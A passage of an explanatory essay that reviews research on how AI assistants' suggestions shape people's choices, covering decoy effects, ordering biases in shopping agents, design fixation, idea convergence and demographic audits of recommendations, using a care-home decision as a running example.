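BIT's own trials of the assistant suggest how this happened. When the decoy was on the list, the AI correctly identified it and explained that it pushes people towards the combined subscription. It then called the combined subscription "the most logical choice, based on a direct comparison", but it had compared it only with print alone. Free web access makes the combination better than print alone, but it doesn't give someone who is happy to read online a reason to spend another $66.

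When there was no decoy, the AI sometimes treated the $125 offer as an "anchor", a high price meant to make the other one look cheap, and so steered people towards the $59 subscription. BIT considers this a misuse of the idea. This advice accounts for about 7 of the 20 extra points, because it raised the cheap subscription's share from 78 to 85 per cent among people who never saw the decoy. The other 13 come from people who did see it.

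The model's advice seems to have flipped from the cheap subscription to the expensive one when BIT added an option that almost nobody should want. That pattern violates regularity, here in the model's advice rather than in people's own choices.

### How far to trust the result

Without AI, the decoy, print alone, didn't raise the share of people choosing the combined subscription. The cheap subscription's share fell by 10 points, so at least 10% of people shown the decoy must have picked it. That drop isn't evidence of an attraction effect, because an added option can take buyers from another without one. Frederick and colleagues had similar trouble reproducing the magazine case.

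The result in the group that had to consult the AI is harder to explain away. Without the decoy, only about 15 per cent of them took the combined subscription. With it, about 45 per cent took one of the two $125 offers. If the decoy had not drawn more people to the combined subscription, about 30 per cent would have had to choose print alone, which is unlikely because the AI had just told them it was a decoy.

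Dropout is a more serious problem. The AI took up to ten seconds to reply, and 30 per cent of the people who had to consult it left before the end, compared with 6 per cent of those without AI. The people who stayed were younger, more likely to have above-median incomes and less likely to have a job. BIT therefore calculated worst-case bounds, which assume that the people who left differed from the others in the way most damaging to the result. Under that assumption, the effect could shrink substantially or reverse.

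The worst case is probably too pessimistic. BIT also analysed all 4,516 people who answered the magazine question, including those who left later, and the difference between the two groups was still 20 points. Some people left before reaching that question, though, so their answers are unknown. The choice was also hypothetical, and Google has since released newer versions of the model.

The AI that prompted reflection did less harm, but there is no sign that it protected anyone. The fall in its group was 7 points larger than without AI. That difference was only marginally significant, and it was smaller among everyone who answered the question. This group also lost the most participants.

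Later in the study, BIT took the AI away and asked people to choose a gym membership, again with a decoy for half of them. The size of the decoy effect didn't differ significantly between the groups, so consulting the AI about magazines doesn't seem to have taught people to spot decoys or made them more vulnerable to the next one.

The same assistant did help with other biases. In one task, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. Those who had paid the hotel $300 were 29 points more likely to stick with it than those who had paid a $30 deposit. Among people who had to consult the AI, the gap was 16 points. The library was the better choice whatever they had paid, and the AI told them so. The best magazine option, by contrast, depends on how much the reader wants a paper copy, which the AI could learn only by asking.

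### Do decoys sway the models themselves?

The BIT experiment measured people's choices. Other researchers have let models choose, starting with systems that are now several generations old. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter for six jobs. Each job required two qualifications, and the instructions described them as equally important. These were the candidates for a nursing job:

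| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy has less experience than the target in both areas, but more experience of patient care than the competitor. Adding a decoy like this made GPT-3.5 more likely to pick the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five of them. For the sixth, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed the effect once the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target. They averaged the results over every order of the candidates, so the order can't explain the effect.

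Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. A year later, BIT similarly found that Gemini could identify the decoy and still recommend its target. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the decoy effect by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

A decoy can also make a bad source look better. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) compared how people and several widely used models rated the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments. The models tended to rate a piece of misinformation as more credible when it appeared with a more blatant one. People did this too, but across fewer topics and conditions.

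*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for the attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects, and found all four. The models' answers also depended on the other options when the prompts asked for lists of pros and cons or for suggestions, which most people seeking advice want rather than a one-letter answer. These findings are qualitative, so they don't show how much a decoy would change an assistant's advice.

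*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a much larger test with a different result. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option on a list. The tasks, such as choosing the label that fits a bank customer's message, had right answers. The researchers started with the correct label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third.

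Adding a label similar to the wrong answer raised the odds of the correct label over the wrong one by about 10 per cent, with an interval of 8 to 13 per cent. The new label took probability mainly from the wrong answer, which it resembled. This is the similarity effect; a decoy effect should have made the wrong answer more likely.

The pattern is clearest when the added label is a paraphrase of the wrong one. Adding the paraphrase lowered the correct label's probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the wrong label's fell from 0.344 to 0.236 and the paraphrase got 0.124. If the paraphrase had been as strong as the original wrong label and had taken from both labels in proportion to their shares, the correct label's probability would have fallen to 0.656/(0.656 + 2 × 0.344), or about 0.49.

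The October 2026 result doesn't contradict the hiring study. Labels for bank messages have no price or years of experience on which one could beat another, so none of the added labels was a decoy in Huber and colleagues' sense. Sorting messages also differs from choosing for someone who has preferences. But the result is a reason to doubt that adding a similar option always makes the existing one more likely to be chosen. If an assistant scored care homes in this way, a company that listed two nearly identical homes might lower each one's chance of ranking first.

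Longer lists also changed the odds more. With four labels on the list, the odds between the original two typically changed by a factor of about 1.3. With 255 labels, mostly from unrelated subjects, the factor was about 2.8, and the added labels tended to push the odds towards the wrong answer. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label made the scores almost independent of the rest of the list, but the model picked the correct label 8.7 points less often.

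### Agents in a supermarket

Some AI systems, called agents, can operate a website for their user and fill a shopping basket. As they shop, they encounter design features such as boxes the shop has already ticked. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to an imitation online supermarket to buy six products for a dinner with friends. The agents chose between two versions of each product. The study used six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the same three companies.

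In some runs, the shop preselected one version. Agents kept it 92 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent when the researchers switched on high reasoning, which makes the model work through the problem before acting. In other runs, the shop marked one version as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose that version 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. The researchers had swapped the versions around so that an agent unaffected by these cues would choose the preselected or marked version 50 per cent of the time.

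On average, more reasoning therefore slightly weakened one kind of influence and slightly strengthened the other, but the effects varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the shop's selection only 48 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent.

Following the satisfaction mark may be reasonable, because the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes and other customers' satisfaction is decent evidence about a product. Keeping whatever the shop had selected is harder to defend. This supermarket had no decoys, but Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bösch that found the decoy effect in such agents.

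### First on the list, or first to reply

A seller may find it easier to move up a list than to invent a decoy. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave shopping agents two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked them to buy the better product. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Effect of viewing a product first, ordinary pairs | Same, when ratings and prices match |
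|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 points | +93 points |
| GPT-5 | +17 points | −5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 points | −47 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 points | −43 points |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it was shown first. When ratings and prices were matched, most of the models chose the product shown second more often, though GPT-5's preference was small and could be due to chance. Thirty people who chose between the ordinary pairs showed a difference of only 4 points, which could also be due to chance.

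Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices most when ratings and prices didn't favor either product. A user may lose little then, because either product would do. Sellers have more at stake, since thousands of agents running on the same model would share the same bias. Order can affect small models even more. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) dropped Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, among others, from a study of hotel rooms because the models kept picking the first room whatever it offered.

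Real markets have more than two products, and a buyer often has to contact sellers to find out what they charge. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) simulates a market where one set of AI agents shops for customers and another replies on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. Her agent searches, messages some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one.

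The researchers scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *V* is what a suitable meal is worth to the customer, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price. If her meal costs $11 on average, *V* is $22, so a suitable restaurant charging $10 leaves her $12 better off. An unsuitable one at the same price leaves her $10 worse off.

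Agents did worse when they saw more restaurants. Careful agents should have done better, because a wrong purchase costs so much. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 was on its minimal reasoning setting, so it might do better on a higher one.) Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers were no better off as a result.

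Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists lead agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, and that agents then accept an early offer. A separate test supports the claim about early offers. Every model chose the first offer to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the model least prone to this, took the first offer 60 per cent of the time when hiring contractors, and the third 13.3 per cent.

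Position in the search results had much less effect on the stronger models' choices. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three identical businesses about equally often at each position, but the small Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed restaurant 57.1 per cent of the time. With these models, a business would have gained more from replying quickly than from ranking higher in the search results.

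### From a seller's list to a person's choice

An assistant that looks things up adds a stage between the seller and the buyer. Suppose the daughter asks for two or three good care homes. The assistant consults an online directory, where the company that owns Birch Court has also listed Cedar Lodge, with the same rating and a higher fee. The assistant then writes a shortlist, and the daughter chooses from it.

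The assistant might copy Cedar Lodge onto the shortlist, so that she faces the decoy herself. It might instead leave Cedar Lodge out as poor value, but still recommend Birch Court more warmly because of the comparison. She would then see a confident recommendation with no sign that Cedar Lodge had influenced it. Or the assistant might discard Cedar Lodge without being influenced, which would protect her from a decoy she would have seen in the directory.

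The effects of influence at the two stages multiply. Let *s* be the chance that Birch Court gets onto the shortlist and *c* the chance that the daughter picks it if it does. The chance that she chooses it is then *s* × *c*. With made-up figures, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4 give 20 per cent. If the seller's listing raises *s* to 0.7 and a warmer description raises *c* to 0.5, these two modest-looking changes together raise the result to 35 per cent.

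There is good evidence that the way sellers present their options can change what a model picks, though the effect varies with the model and the kind of influence. The direct evidence on decoys comes mostly from older models, while the 2026 supermarket study covers preselected products and satisfaction marks. Most of these experiments asked for a single choice. If a model must name one home, a decoy may settle a near tie, but a shortlist of three has room for both Birch Court and Elm House. The influence could be weaker when a model draws up a shortlist than the single-choice results suggest. Xie and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also asked for suggestions.

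There is strong evidence that an assistant's answer affects what a person chooses when someone has instructed the model to sell. Salvi and colleagues showed this with sponsored books. BIT's assistant had no such instruction, but its advice still seems to have changed what people chose.

But BIT's participants could see the whole menu, including the decoy. The AI may have passed on its own flawed judgement, or it may have drawn people's attention to a comparison they then made themselves. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary separately whether they show the decoy to the AI and whether they show it to the person. If people still moved towards the target when only the AI had been shown the decoy, the decoy must have influenced them through the AI's advice.

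None of these experiments follows a decoy from a seller's list through an assistant's shortlist to a person's decision. A researcher could do this with the care homes by adding Cedar Lodge to the directory for a random half of the searches, letting the assistant write its shortlists as usual, and recording which home people choose. It would also help to record how often Cedar Lodge reaches the shortlist, since people who see it might notice that it is the worse deal.

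## Does the first suggestion limit what people think of next?

After reading the assistant's four suggestions, the daughter can still add her own ideas, but the list may affect which ones she thinks of. *Design fixation* occurs when people trying to produce new ideas stick to the features of an example they have seen.

Jansson and Smith introduced the term "design fixation" in 1991. They asked student designers to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some students also got a picture of an existing solution. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) explains that these examples had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief. Students who saw the pictures tended to copy the flaws, even when told to avoid particular features. The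 coffee-cup brief, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces, so any design with a straw failed the task.

In *Using Precedents in a Design Task*, the researchers listed the example's main features in advance, gave the students an hour, and counted how many of those features appeared in each new design. Any two coffee cups have something in common, so the evidence for fixation is the difference in counts between students who saw the picture and students who didn't.

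*Fixation Effects* (1993) reports that most attempts by other researchers to reproduce the effect failed, and that what looked like fixation was sometimes closely related to how familiar people were with existing designs. For example, someone who draws an ordinary bicycle rack may have remembered it from a car park. Purcell and Gero later found fixation in mechanical engineers but not in industrial designers, whose training encourages them to be different.

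Findings also conflict on whether a warning helps. In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003) gave the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems to 89 undergraduates who weren't designers. Participants who were shown a flawed example copied features from it, but telling people to avoid its flaws removed the effect, contrary to the 1991 result. *Following the wrong footsteps*, by the same researchers, again found that such instructions reduced fixation, including in a group of 60 people who didn't have to think aloud.

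These warnings pointed to specific flaws that the researchers already knew about. An assistant can't warn the daughter that its list leaves out her brother without adding him to the list. It could only give her a more general warning, such as telling her to think beyond the four suggestions, and these experiments didn't test that.

### When an example helps

Seeing examples can make people's ideas less varied but more novel. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 studies and found that people who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas and more ideas related to the examples. Their ideas were also more novel, and people who copied more tended to produce better solutions. Examples helped most when they were few and uncommon.

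Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to explore one unfamiliar category in depth instead of moving between several familiar ones. Suppose the assistant mentions homesharing, in which a lodger pays little or no rent in return for company and some help around the house. The daughter might then think of a student nurse, a retired neighbour, or a cousin who needs a room. These all belong to one category, but she might not have thought of any of them without the example. If the assistant had suggested a care home instead, she might have thought only of other care homes.

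The link between copying and quality is a correlation, and it presumably depends on the example being good. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) likewise proposes that some kinds of example restrict people and others stimulate them. Designers also value novelty for its own sake, whereas the daughter needs an arrangement that suits her mother, even if it is ordinary. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that methods and results varied greatly, so the average obscures large differences between studies.

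### Drawing a chatbot

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are still limited by the first example they see when they can ask an AI model for as many more as they like. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers had listed in advance.

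Twenty people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. The researchers scored the sketches on four measures:

- *Fixation* is the share of the robot's 14 features that appear in a sketch.
- *Fluency* is the number of sketches a person made.
- *Variety* is the number of different kinds of sketch a person made, minus one, divided by 82. (Two raters had sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds.)
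- *Originality* is the share of the other participants who didn't draw that kind of sketch.

The next table converts the researchers' statistical estimates into more familiar units, so the figures are approximate.

| Measure | No help | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 24% of features | 33% | 35% |
| Fluency | – | 39% fewer sketches than with no help | 19% fewer |
| Variety | – | 33% lower than with no help | 25% lower |
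| Originality | 86% | 85% | 83% |

A typical sketch had about three of the robot's features when people worked alone and about five when they used Midjourney. The evidence for this increase is strong. The falls in fluency and variety with Midjourney are much less certain, because the 89 per cent intervals for both include no change. The researchers describe the effects on originality as negligible.

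Google Images did about as much harm as Midjourney, and apparently more to fluency and variety. The 2-point difference in fixation between the two tools is much smaller than its uncertainty. So the experiment is better evidence that looking for inspiration can backfire than that AI is especially harmful. Some of the harm came from spending time looking instead of drawing. Once the researchers adjusted for sketching time, Midjourney had no clear effect on the number of sketches.

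### From the robot to the AI's pictures

People using Midjourney often asked for more of what they had just seen. Of their 117 requests, 44 per cent contained a word from the written brief, and 57 per cent contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". One person began with "kind loving caring robot". Humanoid robots appeared in 44 per cent of Midjourney's pictures, and people then drew robots.

Sketches had more of the example's features when the latest Midjourney pictures also had more of them, with a correlation of 0.56 across 82 sketches. The pictures may have influenced the sketches, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because someone already set on robots would both ask Midjourney for robots and draw them.

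Other people moved on from the robot but got stuck on something else. One typed "goddess", got pictures of women's faces, and drew three similar faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*. Their fixation score misses it because a woman's face has few of the robot's features, so the score may understate how much people copied from Midjourney. But not everyone got stuck. Another participant started with "dragon", moved on to a robot that looked like Einstein, and ended with an abstract design unlike the example.

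Like these requests, the daughter's question, "Should I move my mother into a care home?", gives the assistant an example. Three of the assistant's four suggestions would also move her mother out of her own house. If the daughter then compares live-in carers, she will have looked beyond the care home but will still be working from the assistant's list.

The evidence doesn't establish that parallel, since drawing an avatar is very different from arranging care. The experiment also used a 2023 version of Midjourney, and later research hasn't settled the question. *Inkspire* (2025) describes experimental results on generative AI and design fixation as contradictory. It also cites earlier research in which polished images led to more fixation than rough sketches. If the same is true of text, a neatly written list might narrow people's thinking more than rough notes would, though that is a guess.

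*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea of design fixation to the models as well as their users. A model that keeps producing variations on one idea could narrow a user's thinking even if the user asks for more ideas.

### One person's ideas and everyone's

Fixation occurs when one person's ideas stay close to an example they have seen. A separate worry is that many people will have the same ideas because they consulted the same model. The group's ideas could then become less varied, even if each person considers a wider range than before.

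Suppose three daughters with similar problems each think of two options, with no overlap, so together they have six. They then ask the same assistant, which gives them all the same four suggestions, and they forget their own ideas. Each daughter now has four options instead of two, but together they have four instead of six.

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more alike. The researchers measured similarity by turning each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how close the lists were.

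*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) also compared different people's ideas. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those who used ChatGPT came up with much more similar toys than those who didn't, and several gave their toys the same name. An earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, described in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that a group's ideas varied less in meaning when its members used a language model than when they used another creativity tool.

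Asking a model to vary its suggestions can help within one conversation. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4 a short summary of the product ideas it had already produced and told it not to repeat them. But an assistant talking to the daughter doesn't normally have a list of what it has told other families, so it can't use this method to avoid giving her the same suggestions.

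Convergence matters less to the daughter than to an inventor. A toy company gains nothing from the tenth version of the same toy, but sheltered housing can suit her mother just as well if other families choose it too, unless they all join the same waiting list. Convergence matters to the daughter mainly if the shared list of options leaves out something suitable. Families who would have thought of that option may then stop doing so, leaving fewer people who have tried it and can tell her about it.

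### Anchoring on a number

A first suggestion can also influence people's estimates of quantities, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10, and 45 per cent among people who saw 65.

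A simple measure of anchoring is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. A value of 0 would mean the wheel had no effect, and 1 would mean the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

An assistant's answer could have both effects. If it says a live-in carer costs £1,500 a week, the daughter may expect other kinds of care to cost a similar amount. This is anchoring, and a price list would help correct it. Unlike the wheel's number, which was plainly irrelevant, the assistant's price may be good evidence, and if so she would be right to move her estimate towards it. If she considers only arrangements in which someone stays overnight, that looks more like fixation, and a price list won't remind her of the day centre.

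### Own ideas first, or the AI's?

The daughter could protect her own ideas by writing them down before she asks the assistant. Qin and colleagues tested this order by asking 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim (for example, that urine doesn't relieve a jellyfish sting and can make it worse). Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

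| Measure | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in own creativity, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Feeling of being the author, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Time taken | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The difference in the number of ideas wasn't quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). The difference in similarity was significant, and Qin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that using the AI from the start led to fixation.

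Part of that difference comes from the design of the experiment. People in the second group wrote their first three ideas before they had seen any of the AI's, so they couldn't have copied those. The similarity score also seems to depend on how many ideas the AI gave. For each of a person's ideas, the researchers calculated its similarity *c* to every one of the *k* ideas that the AI had given her, and combined them as

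√(*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c_k*²).

A person's idea that has a similarity of 0.3 to each of four AI ideas scores 0.6, but the same idea would score 0.9 if it had that similarity to each of nine AI ideas, even though it would be no closer to any of them. People who had the AI throughout had more chances to ask it for ideas, which could have raised their scores.

The researchers also measured how much each person's own ideas differed from one another in meaning. The groups did not differ significantly, and the reported statistic suggests that variety was, if anything, slightly higher among people who had the AI from the start. So the study gives little reason to think that seeing the AI's ideas first makes a person's thinking less varied. It gives better evidence that people who write first end up with more material of their own and feel that the result is theirs.

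Earlier research on the timing of examples is also inconclusive. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which seeing examples early or repeatedly improved creativity, and others in which students benefited more from learning materials after first working on a concept themselves.

Some people may be unable to think of any options themselves. In the timing experiment, 13 participants said the AI made them feel more capable, for instance by giving them ideas they had never considered, while 15 said it made them less confident or lazier. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the less creative writers gained the most from the AI's ideas. If a woman can't think of anything to do after her mother's first fall, four ordinary suggestions may help her more than being asked for three of her own.

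### Before or after the daughter's list

Suppose the daughter spends two minutes listing her options before she opens the assistant. She writes "care home", "carers coming in" and, after a pause, her brother's name. She then reads the assistant's four suggestions and adds sheltered housing and a live-in carer. If she had read the suggestions first, she would still have learned about sheltered housing, but she might have stopped thinking of options before her brother came to mind.

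How much writing first helps depends on how much the list interferes with her own thinking, and nobody has measured that for a decision like hers. Suppose, as before, that she has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of her brother by herself, and that reading the list first would halve it. Out of every 100 people in her position, 10 more would then think of their brother if they wrote first. If reading the list had no effect on her thinking, the order wouldn't matter. If it reminded her that she could ask relatives for help, reading it first would be better.

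Writing first also doesn't stop her from focusing on the care home, because she had that in mind before she asked anyone. She may keep producing variations on it, as the Oklahoma students did with their parking ideas, and an unexpected suggestion from the assistant may then be the best way to get her thinking about other options.

If she shows the assistant her list, it can avoid repeating her ideas, but it may also stay close to them, as Midjourney did when people asked for robots. She could instead keep the list to herself, describe her mother's situation without mentioning a care home, and compare her list with the assistant's afterwards. The assistant could also ask for her ideas before giving its own, but she may have asked because she had run out of them.

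## Do assistants offer different options to different kinds of people?

Suppose the daughter's brother had asked the assistant the same question, "Should I move my mother into a care home?" He might have got the same four suggestions, or the assistant might have been quicker to suggest a live-in carer and slower to suggest that he take her in himself.

Researchers look for such differences with a *counterfactual audit*, in which they send a model the same request repeatedly and change only the user's stated or implied identity. Economists used a similar approach before chatbots existed. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that made-up job applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, got 50 per cent more callbacks than applications with names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

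### How an audit works

The tester first fixes the wording of the request. She then changes one thing, such as the name in the assistant's stored memory of the user, and collects many answers for each version. One answer each isn't enough, because models choose their words partly at random and can give the same person different lists. Suppose she gets these two lists (both invented):

| Sarah's list | David's list |
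|---|---|
| Care home | Care home |
| Sheltered housing | Sheltered housing |
| Visiting carers | Visiting carers |
| Take her in yourself | Live-in carer |
| Share the visits with your brother | Day centre |

The lists share three options out of seven distinct options in total, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical lists would score 1. To interpret the 0.43, the tester needs to know how much two lists written for Sarah overlap on average. If that average is also 0.43, the name has made no visible difference, but if it is 0.67, the score for two lists that share four options, the name probably has made a difference.

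Overlap doesn't show which options changed, so the tester also counts how often each one appears. If "take her in yourself" is in 60 of Sarah's 100 lists and 40 of David's, then in a random pair of lists there is a 36 per cent chance that only Sarah's has it (0.6 × 0.6) and a 16 per cent chance that only David's does (0.4 × 0.4). *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the second kind of figure from the first, so that random variation cancels out. The result here is 20 percentage points, the same as the gap between 60 and 40 per cent.

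The last step is to allow for the number of comparisons. If the tester checks ten options at the usual 5 per cent threshold, she has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by ten, which makes it 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. The gap between 60 and 40 just passes, because a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries.

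The daughter couldn't discover this gap from her own list, because the list looks sensible with or without the option. She would need nearly a hundred answers under each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### Students and universities

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) told six models to act as an experienced school counsellor. The models read 900 short descriptions of students and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as whether to recommend going straight to work or applying to a good university. One version of each description said only "a student", and 14 others added a label such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male". The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4.

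The study pooled the results from the six models and compared each labelled group with the plain student, in 756 combinations of group, situation and level of detail. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant in 111 of these, or 14.7 per cent. Without a correction, chance alone would have produced about 38 significant differences.

Class had the most consistent effect. When the description included little more than the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the plain student in graduation planning, and affluent students scored 0.39 points above.

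The results for race were more mixed. African American female students scored 0.37 above the plain student in college counselling, although research suggests that teachers tend to underestimate these students. Hispanic male students scored 0.36 below the plain student in decisions about extracurricular activities. When a description was vaguely negative ("inconsistent and sometimes disengaged"), nearly every labelled group scored higher than the plain student.

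The average gap, in either direction, was 0.19 when descriptions were vague but 0.07 when they included concrete information such as grades and attendance. Among the models, GPT-5.2 treated only one of the 14 groups, working-class students, significantly differently from the plain student, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students.

These scores are judgements about a student, and a lower score doesn't prove that the student would get a worse list. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) examined lists from three small open models, using 360 invented students who differed in gender, nationality and financial background. Each student asked for three universities with a master's programme where they had "a good chance of acceptance". A university ranked *R* in the world got a reputation score of (1200 − *R*)/1199, or zero if it was unranked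 or ranked below 1200th.

| Model | Score, high-class background | Score, low-class background | Fall | Equivalent ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.57 | 41% | 44th and 513th |
| Gemma-7B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 16% | 416th and 539th |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 12% | 116th and 249th |

The ranks only translate the average scores. An average of 513th could come from a mixture of famous and unranked universities.

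Some of the fall may be reasonable, because a student who mentions money may want somewhere cheaper, but these students had asked where they would get in, and having less money doesn't lower a student's grades. Shailya and colleagues point out that many universities offer scholarships, which a student may never look into if the model leaves those universities out. The models are much smaller than those behind the main assistants, so the 41 per cent is weak evidence about what ChatGPT would do.

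### Restaurants, homes and hair oil

More recent models also vary their suggestions by class. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. For each neighbourhood, they gave the models the same 100 real restaurants and asked for ten that would suit one of 320 invented people, who differed in income, age, sex and place of residence.

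The restaurants suggested to people earning over $200,000 cost 117 per cent more per transaction than those suggested to people earning under $25,000, and had 37 per cent fewer visitors. Tourists got more expensive suggestions than locals with the same income. The differences between men and women were smaller, with women getting slightly cheaper and less popular places. Each person got only one answer from each model, but the averages cover hundreds of neighbourhoods.

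American law forbids estate agents to steer buyers towards or away from areas because of the buyers' race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to recommend five zip codes to home buyers in four cities. The buyers said they were Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race. The researchers then checked whether the models recommended a zip code more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race.

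When the models had no information about a Black buyer except race, generally only one of the seven steered the buyer towards Black areas in Chicago, Houston and New York, though more did in Los Angeles. Steering usually became more common once buyers said what kind of home and neighbourhood they wanted. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet mostly suggested majority-Black zip codes on the South Side to Black families, often in poorer areas. They mostly suggested the North Side to other families with the same wishes.

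The wording of these requests may explain part of the pattern. The family's request included subjective qualities such as safety and community, which are open to interpretation. A request about budget and commuting led to little steering outside Houston.

Houston was also an exception because the models there steered Black buyers away from Black areas once the buyers had stated their preferences. White buyers got mostly White areas in every city, but this result is harder to interpret because they might get much the same list without mentioning race. Samad and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of GPT-4 in which the recommendations for buyers who didn't state their race were most like those for White buyers.

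For shopping, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. Words such as "hair", "oil" and "lotion" marked the lists for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" those for White people. No words stood out for Latino people. The study is small, with 225 answers, and its prompt asked why the group in question would need each product. A model could hardly answer that without generalising about the group. (The results for men and women are unclear, because the text and the table contradict each other.)

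### Names, dialects and labels

All five of these audits told the model outright who the person was. Real users more often reveal this indirectly. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) show that using indirect cues can change the result. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The requests signalled race or gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and some signalled race through dialect. Each answer was a number or a yes or no, and the right answer never depended on race or gender.

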